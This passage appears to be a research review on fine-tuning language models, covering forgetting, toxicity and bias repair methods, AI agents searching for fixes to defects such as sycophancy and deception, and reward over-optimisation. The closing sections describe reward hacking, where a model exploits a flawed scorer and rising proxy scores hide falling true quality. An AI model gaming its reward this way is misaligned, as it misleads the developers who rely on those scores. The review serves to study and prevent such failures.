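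The fit was closer, at 96%, for a small network that the researchers could train hundreds of times. The network had learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how well it still recognised clothes. In one version of reference matching, the reference label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. These labels were all correct, but training on them moved the network far from its starting probabilities, and it forgot more than a network trained on a reward.

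Reference matching did best of all when the labels came from the starting network's own distribution over correct answers, which is the filtered distribution described earlier. This result shows that preventing forgetting does not require reward training. In a language-model experiment, reference matching on text from a reward-trained model gave about the same trade-off as reward training.

The bakery example has the same pattern. If two models each explain the rent 99% of the time, KL(π0‖π) is 2.30 nats for one that keeps the starting proportions among the explanations and about 3.62 nats for one that gives the expert's text 97% of the time.

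Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training leads to the perfect model closest to the starting one. Neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, and the proof also assumes that training fits each batch of filtered responses almost completely before drawing the next. Reward training in tiny steps kept the bakery model fairly close to its starting point but didn't find the minimum distance. The model ended up about 1.2 nats away by the previous section's measure, while the closest model with the same expected desirability is 0.96 nats away.

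Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between how far a model moved and how much it forgot, with a correlation of 0.52. GRPO moved models least and made them forget least, but the two kinds of fine-tuning did not fit the pattern that models that move less forget less. When Llama-3.2-1B learned MMLU, fine-tuning on its own collected answers moved it less than fine-tuning on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4 nats) but made it forget more.

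That result also counts against the hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026) that forgetting comes from training on tokens to which the starting model assigns low probability. A model assigns its own answers about as high a probability as it assigns any text. Training on improbable references may still cause forgetting, but training on probable ones evidently does not guarantee that the model avoids it.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation with bell curves. The starting model has a large curve for its existing knowledge and a smaller one that must move to fit the new task. Minimising the forward KL, as reference matching does, stretches the small curve and then takes probability from the large one. Minimising the reverse KL moves the small curve and barely changes the large one.

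The simulation's results depend heavily on its set-up. When the model had only one curve, the reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than the forward KL (0.70 against 0.64, measured as lost overlap with the old knowledge). The reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far away. In the two-curve comparison, the learning rate (the size of each training step) was 15 times as high for the forward KL as for the reverse KL, because the model failed to learn the task with the forward KL at the lower rate.

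### How correct references can teach mistakes

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to follow exactly. The model answers each prompt with one token. Half the tokens have one meaning and half have another, and every token with the right meaning earns a reward of 1.

In the bakery example, suppose the prompt is a business plan and the answer is one word. "Loss" and "shortfall" mean the business would lose money, while "profit" and "surplus" mean it would make money. A list of numbers x describes the plan. One direction in x determines the right answer, and others represent details such as the kind of business. Each word a has weights w_a and gets the score w_a · x, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model answers with the highest-scoring word.

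With step size η, the updates after one prompt are

w_a ← w_a + η [1(a = a\*) − π(a|x)] x for reference matching, where a\* is the reference's word

w_a ← w_a + η π(a|x) [R(a, x) − R̄(x)] x for the reward, where R̄ is the average reward

Liang and colleagues split each word's weights into two parts. The semantic part is the average over words with the same meaning, and the style part is the word's difference from that average. They prove that, for the same model and prompt, training with a reward and matching reference responses both move the gap between the two meanings' semantic parts in the same direction. The reward's step is smaller because it equals the reference-matching step multiplied by the probability the model already gives to the right meaning.

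The style parts behave differently. If "loss" and "shortfall" start out equally probable, the reward raises both equally and their style parts stay at zero. But if the references always use "shortfall" for plans that lose money, and use "profit" and "surplus" equally often for the rest, reference matching learns the preference for "shortfall" and associates it with whatever the training prompts have in common. If the prompts are all bakery plans, the score of "shortfall" rises on bakery plans in general, including profitable ones.

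The table shows how this could affect a bakery plan that would make a small profit.

| Word | Semantic part | Style part after training | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Surplus | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Shortfall | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.3 |

The model now answers "shortfall", which is wrong, although every reference was correct. Liang and colleagues prove that such errors occur when a model that has no style preferences and is perfectly accurate on an old task learns a new one. The new prompts must share some feature, and the references for one meaning must be more concentrated on a single wording than those for the other. Reference matching then causes errors on both tasks for a time, while the exact reward update causes none.

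In this model, the errors disappear on both tasks if training continues with small enough steps. They depend partly on choosing the highest-scoring word. If the software drew a word at random according to the probabilities in the example, the chance of a wrong answer would rise only from 40% to 43%.

Other assumptions also limit the result. The model is linear, writes a single token and applies the same rule for right and wrong answers to every task. The reward update sums exactly over all possible words, whereas real training samples a few responses, which introduces random style preferences. Real models also start with preferences, which the reward update can strengthen, as it did for the plain explanation in the bakery example.

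In the analysis, the score still contributes to retention by giving every correct wording the same credit. In simulations where each step averaged over very many prompts, the gap between the two methods disappeared when the references used all correct words with equal frequency. This agrees with what Hou and colleagues found when they added more varied solutions.

### A teacher's probabilities in place of a score

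If fitting someone else's style causes forgetting, a training signal that carries that style should cause forgetting even when the model trains on its own responses. On-policy distillation can test this. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. At each point in that response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of a second model, called the teacher.

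If the bakery student opens with "What an exciting plan", which isn't in the expert's reference, the teacher can still make "but" more likely as the next word.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains that distillation over whole responses is a policy-gradient method with the reward

ln [π_T(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π_T is the teacher. Token-level distillation compares the two models separately at each point and ignores how a token affects the rest of the response. In both versions, the student earns credit for resembling the teacher.

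Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, used this method to separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of the text's source. They trained Qwen models on mathematics by reference matching and by a reward for correct answers. Each trained model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of its starting model. The table gives the change in accuracy on mathematics, followed by the average change on seven other tests, in percentage points.

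| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | +9.79 / −4.50 | +16.00 / −2.83 |
| Reward for correct answers | +6.48 / +0.23 | +14.07 / +0.75 |
| Distillation from the reference-matched model | +2.21 / −2.72 | +13.02 / −4.14 |
| Distillation from the reward-trained model | +6.17 / −0.24 | +14.16 / +0.75 |

Students in both distillation rows learned from their own responses, but only those whose teachers were trained to match reference responses forgot much. The Qwen3-8B student forgot even more than its teacher had. Training a model on its own responses is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was an exception and forgot little under any of these methods.

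These experiments also weaken the case for linking forgetting to how much a model's predictions change on the new task. When the larger Qwen3-8B starting model taught Qwen2.5-7B, the student's predictions on mathematics changed by 0.006 nats in Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence), compared with 0.041 for reward training. But its predictions on the other tests changed about three times as much as with the reward, and it lost 2.70 points there. It also became worse at mathematics, although the teacher was better than the student in both areas. Xu and colleagues found that changes in predictions on the other tests tracked forgetting more consistently than changes on mathematics did.

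The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained with the forward KL instead of the reverse KL scored below their starting models on tests of instruction following and open-ended requests.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt. The bakery developer could put the expert's reference in one copy's prompt and use that copy's probabilities to train a second copy without the reference. The second copy would learn from the reference without having to reproduce it. Liang and colleagues describe a method of this kind that reduced forgetting while a model learned new skills.

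Xu and colleagues had less success when the teacher copy saw worked solutions. Accuracy outside mathematics fell by less than half a point in the four models in their main results, but mathematics scores changed by between −3.01 and +1.05 points. The low forgetting is less impressive because the models learned almost nothing.

### Smaller steps and earlier stopping

Some of the forgetting may come from how developers run reference matching. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to one-tenth when fine-tuning a model on its own collected answers. The model forgot less, but it didn't reach the same target accuracy even after more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for reference matching, and none closed the gap with training on the reward. Neither group mixed general training data into the new task, a long-standing precaution against forgetting, so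 their results don't show how much that would help.

Stopping earlier makes a larger difference in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025). One task was a card game in which a model combines four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and a second test changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. During reference matching, accuracy with the changed values peaked early and then fell, while accuracy with the original values kept rising. The training loss did not show the drop in accuracy.

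Reward training then recovered much of the lost ability but rarely exceeded the early peak. It helped only when the model could already solve roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems before reward training began. The bakery model, at 36%, would fall just below that range, though the figures come from a single game.

A broader experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Here the reward stage followed reference matching on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics.

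| Average or test | Early peak | End of reference matching | After the reward stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning (average) | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Other tests (average) | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |

This comparison unfairly favours the early peak, because Jin and colleagues identified it from the results on the other tests. A developer could still monitor older skills during training and stop when they begin to decline. In this experiment, this would have avoided most of the forgetting, but the mathematics score would have been about three points lower.

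### From exam answers to conduct

In the bakery example, these results suggest that more users would learn about the rent because of the score, and that much of the protection against side effects would come from using fresh responses from the model. That protection would be weaker if the score also favoured a particular style.

This condition is easy to meet in mathematics, where a program that checks the final answer gives the same credit however the model words its reasoning. Scores for conduct usually depend more on how a response is written. The reward model that Li and colleagues tested gave higher scores to very long responses, and the gated courtesy score in the bakery example rewards the expert's style. A model trained on its own responses with such a score can still move a long way from its starting point, so the low forgetting seen in mathematics may not carry over in full.

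Most of these studies measure damage to a model's behaviour from training that was not meant to correct it. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's responses to everyday requests beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training. After reference matching on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, the rate fell to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0% respectively, while after GRPO it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%.

A rate of zero suggests the model had begun to answer ordinary requests in the format of an arithmetic puzzle. That change might be easy to reverse, but Shenfeld and colleagues also found changes beyond format. They compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reward training and 0.56 after reference matching, where 1 means no change.

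An experiment in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to correcting conduct. A 7-billion-parameter teacher had written safety instructions, and a 3-billion-parameter student learned to behave as if it had them too. Training on the student's own text gave higher accuracy than training without it, both on a safety test and, by about 4 points, on medical questions. This supports using the model's own responses for conduct as well, though it is one result from one pair of models, and the training used a teacher rather than a score.

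The bakery developer has particular reason to fear that the model will start finding fault with every plan, a side effect that none of these tests would reveal. To detect this, the developer would have to include sound business plans among the test prompts and count how often the model invents an error.

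## How well has each approach repaired known defects?

Repair studies start with a known defect and measure how much of it remains after training, whereas many of the experiments on forgetting taught a model a new task and measured what it lost. Toxic text is a popular test case because a classifier can score thousands of outputs quickly.

To check for damage, these studies usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average token loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely ones. A large increase means the model has become much worse at predicting normal writing. But perplexity would not reveal that the bakery model had started to report nonexistent errors in sound business plans.

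### Good examples for one part of the model

*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used reference matching to make two versions of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo less toxic. These older models had 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. The training data contained 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia text, each with one toxic and one harmless version, both written by GPT-2 models.

These models process text through a stack of blocks, and IRepair chooses only one block to train at each step. To choose it, IRepair computes the loss on a few toxic continuations and measures how strongly that loss responds to small changes in each block's weights. It then trains the block with the strongest response to raise the probability of the matching harmless continuations. The toxic text is used only to choose the block, and no term in the training loss directly lowers that text's probability.

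The version that worked best also had a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text:

0.5 × (average token loss on harmless continuations) + KL(π‖π0) on ordinary text

For the ordinary text, each model wrote about 15,000 passages without a prompt, and the researchers removed the roughly 1.2% that a classifier rated as toxic.

The test used 1,199 prompts that had led every model in an earlier study to write toxic text. The table gives averages over the three models, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100.

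| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Reference matching, all blocks | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Reference matching, all blocks, with KL penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with KL penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |

IRepair with the penalty removed cut toxicity by 88.7%, compared with 61.8% for DPO. The choice of block mattered a great deal. When Imtiaz and colleagues trained the least responsive block instead, toxicity stayed at 43.4. When they chose the most responsive block in advance and trained only that one, toxicity fell to 4.3 in the larger GPT-2 model but stayed near 40 in the other two models. GPT-Neo's perplexity also hardly changed in that experiment, so the fixed block may have learned very little before training stopped.

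Reference matching did much better here than the bakery example would suggest, probably in part because the models had thousands of harmless references instead of one. GPT-2 models had also written those references, so the style was already close to that of at least two of the three models.

The same experiment almost directly compares reference matching with training on preferences, but the result is inconclusive. With the KL penalty, ordinary reference matching left less toxicity than DPO in the smaller GPT-2 model (13.9 against 15.0) and in the larger one (5.2 against 22.7). In GPT-Neo, it left far more (37.9 against 12.3). The researchers used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of these differences.

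It is also unclear whether the repaired models wrote anything useful, because the study has no human ratings of the text. A model that answered every hostile prompt with a bland sentence from an encyclopedia could do well on both measures in the table.

### Correcting a single wrong token

Wrong tokens are easier to locate in code, where a short task may have only one expected answer. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, count a failure wherever the model's most probable token differs from the reference's. Their method, STAR, finds the weights that contributed most to the failure. It then calculates how the model's internal representation would have to move for the reference token to become the most probable, and solves for a weight change to produce that movement. During training, STAR takes the size of each adjustment from this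 solution and its direction from the gradient.

STAR raised CodeLlama-7B's share of correct tokens on a set of short Python tasks from 76.6% to 94.7%. But Gu and colleagues measured this on the same examples they had used for the repair, so the result shows that the model learned the given answers and is only weak evidence that it writes better code.

Repairing one wrong token can introduce an error elsewhere. In one example, StarCoder2-7B had to write a command that submits a job to several computers. The correct command contains an option called "nodes" and ends with the file name "job.sh", but the model wrote "script.sh". After STAR repaired the wrong tokens one at a time, the file name was right, but the model also wrote "job" in place of "nodes" near the start of the command. An older method, MINT, corrected the file name too, but put "job" where the word "path" belonged. After ordinary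 gradient descent on several failures together, the model wrote the whole command correctly.

A model uses the same weights to choose tokens in many contexts, so raising the probability of "job" in one context can raise it in others. Gu and colleagues tested for this with 450 examples, measuring how far each repair carried over to examples that needed the same token and how far it left unrelated ones unchanged. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

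| Method | Carries over, CodeLlama-7B | Leaves others alone, CodeLlama-7B | Carries over, StarCoder2-7B | Leaves others alone, StarCoder2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| MINT | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| STAR | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

MINT avoided side effects by changing almost nothing beyond the example it repaired. STAR achieved a reasonable balance in StarCoder2-7B, but in CodeLlama-7B it affected unrelated examples almost as much as gradient descent did. If a bakery developer raised the probability of "rent" in this way, the model might also mention rent in plans where it was already budgeted correctly.

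### Removing a token without choosing its replacement

When many replacements would be acceptable, the developer doesn't have to supply one. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, argue that supplied corrections can be "overly prescriptive" for faults such as toxicity. In their method, the starting model writes responses and a detector marks the unwanted tokens. At each marked token, the training target is the starting model's own distribution with that token's probability set to zero and the others rescaled. At all other tokens, the target is the starting model's distribution, unchanged.

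Suppose the bakery model has written "Your profit looks" and gives "healthy" a probability of 0.6, "thin" 0.3 and "negative" 0.1. If the detector marks "healthy", the new targets are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The unlikelihood loss would also push "healthy" towards zero, but it would be just as low if all the probability went to "thin" or to a stray question mark.

The experiments showed this difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 220 million parameters to reply to online comments, and 8.2% of its replies were toxic. They compared versions of each method that removed at least 75% of the toxic replies. Since the aim was to change as little as possible, they used BLEU to measure how closely the new replies resembled the old ones.

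| Training | Toxic replies | Similarity to the starting model's replies (BLEU) | Stray "??" in the test replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Unlikelihood, with ordinary loss on other tokens | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |

The last row gives one of several variants of the method, which differ in the direction of the KL divergence. The method's advantage was smaller in stopping a model from inventing details in news summaries. Only one variant reached a 75% reduction, and its summaries were no closer to the originals than those from unlikelihood training (49.2 against 50.3), though they had fewer stray question marks. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the method struggled to remove more than half of the invented details. In both tasks, the detector that marked tokens for training also graded the final text.

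A change that is minimal at each token can be large for the whole response. Suppose the flattering reply and the expert's reference both begin by thanking the user, and the detector marks the first word of the praise after this opening. The model still gives the opening 61% of the time, but it can now continue only with the expert's text, so the probability of that text rises from 0.01 to 0.61. This moves the model 2.51 nats from its starting point. Removing the praise from the distribution over whole responses and rescaling the rest would move it only 0.92 nats.

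Like unlikelihood training, the method needs a token to mark, so it suits insults and invented names better than the omission in the bakery praise.

### Turning a toxic sentence into a repair target

Methods for editing facts usually need an old fact and a new one, such as the names of a former and a current prime minister. When a model writes a hostile sentence about a group of people, there is no single correct replacement, because thousands of sentences would do. Hsu and colleagues designed FORGE to construct a target from the model's own alternatives, working through a sentence in five steps.

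1. The model continues a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. A toxicity classifier scores the text after every token, and the software stops at the first point where the score exceeds 0.1.
2. The token at that point may not be the cause, so the software looks at the last five tokens. It removes each one in turn and selects the position where removal lowers the toxicity score most.
3. At that position, the software tries each of the model's 30 most probable tokens, lets the model continue from there, and scores the result. Tokens that lead to a score above 0.1 go on a list for suppression. The most probable of the other tokens becomes the replacement.
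4. An editing method changes the weights so that the model prefers the replacement.
5. The model writes the whole sentence again. If the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, the software undoes the edit. Otherwise it keeps the edit and moves further along the sentence.

The third step connects a behavioural defect to methods that need a definite target. It scores a token by the text that follows it, so an ordinary word can go on the list if it regularly leads to an insult. FORGE therefore combines the two approaches in an unusual way, using a score of the model's own text to select the target and then making an edit that promotes one particular token.

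Hsu and colleagues tried two editing methods. One changes the model's output layer, which converts its internal representation into logits. This method searches for a small weight change that raises the replacement's logit at least 0.1 above those of the suppressed tokens, while keeping the model's top choices the same on 50 neutral prompts and in earlier repairs. Because the logits depend linearly on the output layer's weights, the software can check these conditions exactly. The other method changes earlier layers, but only in directions that have little effect on a sample of neutral text.

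FORGE would fail at its first step on the bakery praise, which contains no toxic text for the classifier to find.

### What FORGE achieved, and against what

The tests used prompts that mention people's gender or sex. Hsu and colleagues measured bias by how unevenly toxicity falls on different groups:

B = Σ |T̄ − T_g|

Here T_g is the average toxicity of the model's continuations for group g, and T̄ is the average over all groups. If three groups have toxicity scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, then T̄ is 0.15 and B is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.30. A model that was equally toxic about every group would have a bias of zero, so the average toxicity must also be reported. A model that wrote nonsense could also have low bias, so perplexity matters too.

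For each model, the researchers started with up to 42 prompts for repair and tested the repaired model on 1,886 others. They compared FORGE with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and with LoRA, which here trains a small addition to the output layer. Each cell gives the reduction in bias, then the increase in perplexity.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, output layer | FORGE, earlier layers |
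|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.8% / 26.5% | 92.3% / 407% | 72.3% / 7.4% | 94.1% / 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.1% / 108% | 84.4% / 8,188% | 79.0% / 6.9% | 77.5% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.8% / 20.6% | 87.8% / 3,110% | 87.9% / 6.3% | 77.8% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3% / 69.4% | 94.3% / 7,438% | 80.0% / 20.4% | 99.5% / 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% / 188% | 96.9% / 29,620% | 70.4% / 11.9% | 98.7% / 10.5% |

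FORGE reduced bias by 70.4% to 99.5% and average toxicity by 70.5% to 93.7%, while raising perplexity by at most about 20%. Full fine-tuning reduced bias by similar amounts but left the models barely able to write.

The better place to edit differed between models, much as it did with IRepair. A test that switched off parts of single layers suggested that toxicity in Llama-3.2-1B depended most on a layer that the second editing method can reach, about two thirds of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, where editing the output layer worked better, toxicity depended most on layers close to the output. These findings fit the editing results, though the researchers report the test for only two models.

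The table's comparison with fine-tuning is less informative than it looks. Both fine-tuned versions used the unlikelihood loss to make the toxic continuations less likely, plus the ordinary loss on harmless prompts. Such training can damage a model's writing, as the stray question marks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show. Neither version trained on good responses to the problem prompts or used a reward, so the results can't show whether FORGE is better than reference matching or than raising expected desirability.

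Training for too long also explains much of the damage. When Hsu and colleagues stopped full fine-tuning of GPT-2 as soon as perplexity on separate text had risen by a fifth, bias still fell by 82.6%, and perplexity on the main test rose by 22.9%, compared with 407% without early stopping. This reduced bias more than FORGE did by editing GPT-2's output layer, but raised perplexity about three times as much. Editing the earlier layers was still better on both measures. Hsu and colleagues tried this stopping rule only on GPT-2, so nobody knows how much of the 29,620% perplexity increase in Llama-3.2-3B it would have prevented.

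The same classifier, Detoxify, probably guided the repair and graded the result. The paper names no other classifier and uses one symbol for the score in both roles. The test prompts were new, so the models had not simply memorised the repaired sentences. But if Detoxify misses politely worded contempt, FORGE could steer a model towards it and the model's test score would still improve.

FORGE's guarantees are also weaker than they sound. The final check allows toxicity to rise by up to 0.02 with each edit, and a sentence can have up to 15 edits, so the rule permits a total rise of 0.30, three times the score at which FORGE treats text as toxic. Such a rise seems not to have happened in practice, at least in GPT-2, where the repaired sentences needed fewer than two edits on average and all ended below the threshold.

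The guarantee for single tokens is weak unless the software always takes the most probable token, as FORGE does when it checks a sentence. A logit advantage of 0.1 makes the replacement only 1.11 times as probable as the suppressed token, so a model sampling between just those two would still choose the suppressed one 47.5% of the time.

FORGE's main practical attraction is that it needs few examples. When Hsu and colleagues varied the number of repair prompts for GPT-2 between one and 42, FORGE's results stabilised once it had a modest number, while fine-tuning's results changed sharply with almost every added prompt. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples the repairs used. It reports that only nine of GPT-2's 42 prompts needed repair, but an appendix says that 36 to 40 prompts were used for each model.

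### Letting AI agents search for a repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to repair ten defects, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and social bias. For each defect, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not use text from a stronger model or from the tests.

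The agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five public tests of the defect. Each test measured the share of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result that training closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. Because this mean multiplies the shares, a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on just one test. When Chen and colleagues used a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

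With the full set of tests, the improvements carried over to some extent. For all ten defects, the highest-scoring method improved on the starting model in a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers also ran audits in which another model invented new situations and held conversations of one, three or five turns with the trained model. The selected methods reduced the defect in almost every case. They also helped when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

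The improvements were partial. In two of the full system's runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability, but they acknowledge that their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

The agents' choice of training method depended on the defect:

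- For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had produced itself. This is reference matching with the model's own text.
- For power seeking, 95% used preferences between responses, mostly with DPO.
- For jailbreaks, where users disguise harmful requests, they combined fine-tuning on safe responses with direct edits to the model's tendency to refuse. They later moved towards preference training because it worked better.
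- For concealed uncertainty, where a model answers confidently instead of admitting that it doesn't know, they also moved from fine-tuning to preference training.

These figures cover everything the agents proposed, so they don't show which method won for each defect. They may also reflect what earlier papers recommended, since Chen and colleagues found that the agents tended to follow the dominant literature. The 30-minute limit probably discouraged methods that generate and score new responses throughout training.

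Using the model's own text was more widespread, with 74% of the 1,601 methods proposed across all defects doing so. Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data and concluded that the objective mattered more. This finding is relevant to the choice between matching and scoring, but it comes from a single case.

The agents also did better than people on the seven defects for which human ideas were collected. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 experienced researchers each submitted a plan they could not test and revise, while an agent's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the improvement.

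In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 addressed all ten defects together and could not change the training method. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Training on them brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Here, the audits were used both to guide the search and to measure the final result, so there was no independent test. Even so, a small set of well-chosen examples apparently improved the alignment of a model that had already received some alignment training considerably.

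### A fair comparison of the two objectives

None of these studies directly compares reference matching with training that raises the average score of the model's own responses. Imtiaz and colleagues came closest, since they tested reference matching and DPO on the same models with the same pairs of texts. But their DPO training used a fixed set of pairs, with no scorer judging new responses. Chen and colleagues' agents could choose between kinds of training, and they preferred DPO in one case and fine-tuning in another. Those cases involved different models and different defects, so the choices don't show which method is better.

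Some of the experiments described earlier, such as those on summaries and open-ended requests, compared the objectives directly. But they measured general quality, and a model can improve on that while still flattering its users.

A fair comparison on the bakery defect would start both methods from the same model and use the same judge to select good replies for reference matching and to score new replies for reward training. Both methods would draw the same number of replies, as in the fairer of Hou and colleagues' comparisons. The developer would also have to tune the learning rate and stopping point for each method, because early stopping changed the GPT-2 results so much.

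People who had no part in building the judge would then mark replies to new business plans, both flawed and sound.

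## What happens when the score is partly wrong?

Suppose the bakery developer's scorer is right about four of the five responses, giving 1 to each explanation of the rent and 0 to the praise. But it scores bluntness too highly and gives the insult 1.5. The error looks minor because the insult makes up only 4% of the starting model's replies, or about eight in a sample of 200 marked replies.

The table shows the best possible model at several values of the penalty strength β, calculated with the earlier formula but with the flawed score in place of D. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation.

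| β | Praise | Explanations (all three) | Insult | Average proxy score | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 2.87 |

True desirability, which equals the share of explanations, rises from 0.36 to a peak of 0.66 at β = 0.44 and then falls to 0.06, while the proxy score rises throughout. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They also use the term "reward hacking" when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

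At first, most of the improvement comes from removing praise, which is common and correctly scored. Once little praise is left, the proxy can rise much further only if insults replace explanations. The model initially produces one insult for every nine explanations, and optimisation multiplies that ratio by e^(0.5/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1.

A smaller error only delays the problem. If the insult scored 1.05, the multiplier would still reach 148 at β = 0.01. If it scored exactly 1, insults would keep their one-to-nine ratio to explanations, and desirability would rise towards 0.90 without falling again. Under strong optimisation, a scorer's overall error rate therefore matters less than whether any bad response, however rare, scores higher than the good ones.

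### How much optimisation the data can support

An early study of this effect, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. It optimised language models against a separate proxy reward model and tracked both scores. According to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL distance, then declined. Using a larger language model did not solve the problem. Larger models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL distance.

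DPO has no separate reward model, but it is vulnerable too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods to the formula

R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL distance

and a and b are constants that depend on the model and data. This curve peaks when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = a/b. The formula therefore implies that a model loses its entire gain once its KL distance is about 7.4 times the distance at the peak. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that over-optimisation can begin before training has gone through the data once.

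Aouad and colleagues ask how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They assume that the true scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Moving a model K nats from its starting point can then raise its average true score by at most σ√(2K).

The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among those responses would gain only about as much as the best of 2M random draws from the bell curve. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

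gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The useful KL distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double it, a developer would have to roughly square that number. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and measured how the gold score changed as they selected the proxy's top-scoring response from larger and larger samples. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score closely fitted the predicted square root of log M (R² = 0.992) and fitted √M much less well (0.803). Log M without the square root fitted almost as well as the predicted form (0.990), so the results for that proxy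 hardly distinguish between them. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the predicted form fitted better.

These experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model on the score, and they used preferences from a model rather than from people. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about diminishing returns than for calculating a safe KL distance for the bakery model.

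### Choosing where to stop

In the bakery table, choosing β means choosing a row. A KL penalty can keep the model out of the bottom rows, but even the best β leaves a third of users uninformed. The developer also can't identify the best β from the proxy score, because that score is still rising when true desirability peaks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reached a similar conclusion by experiment. At a given distance from the starting model, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that set-up, the penalty had little benefit over stopping training earlier.

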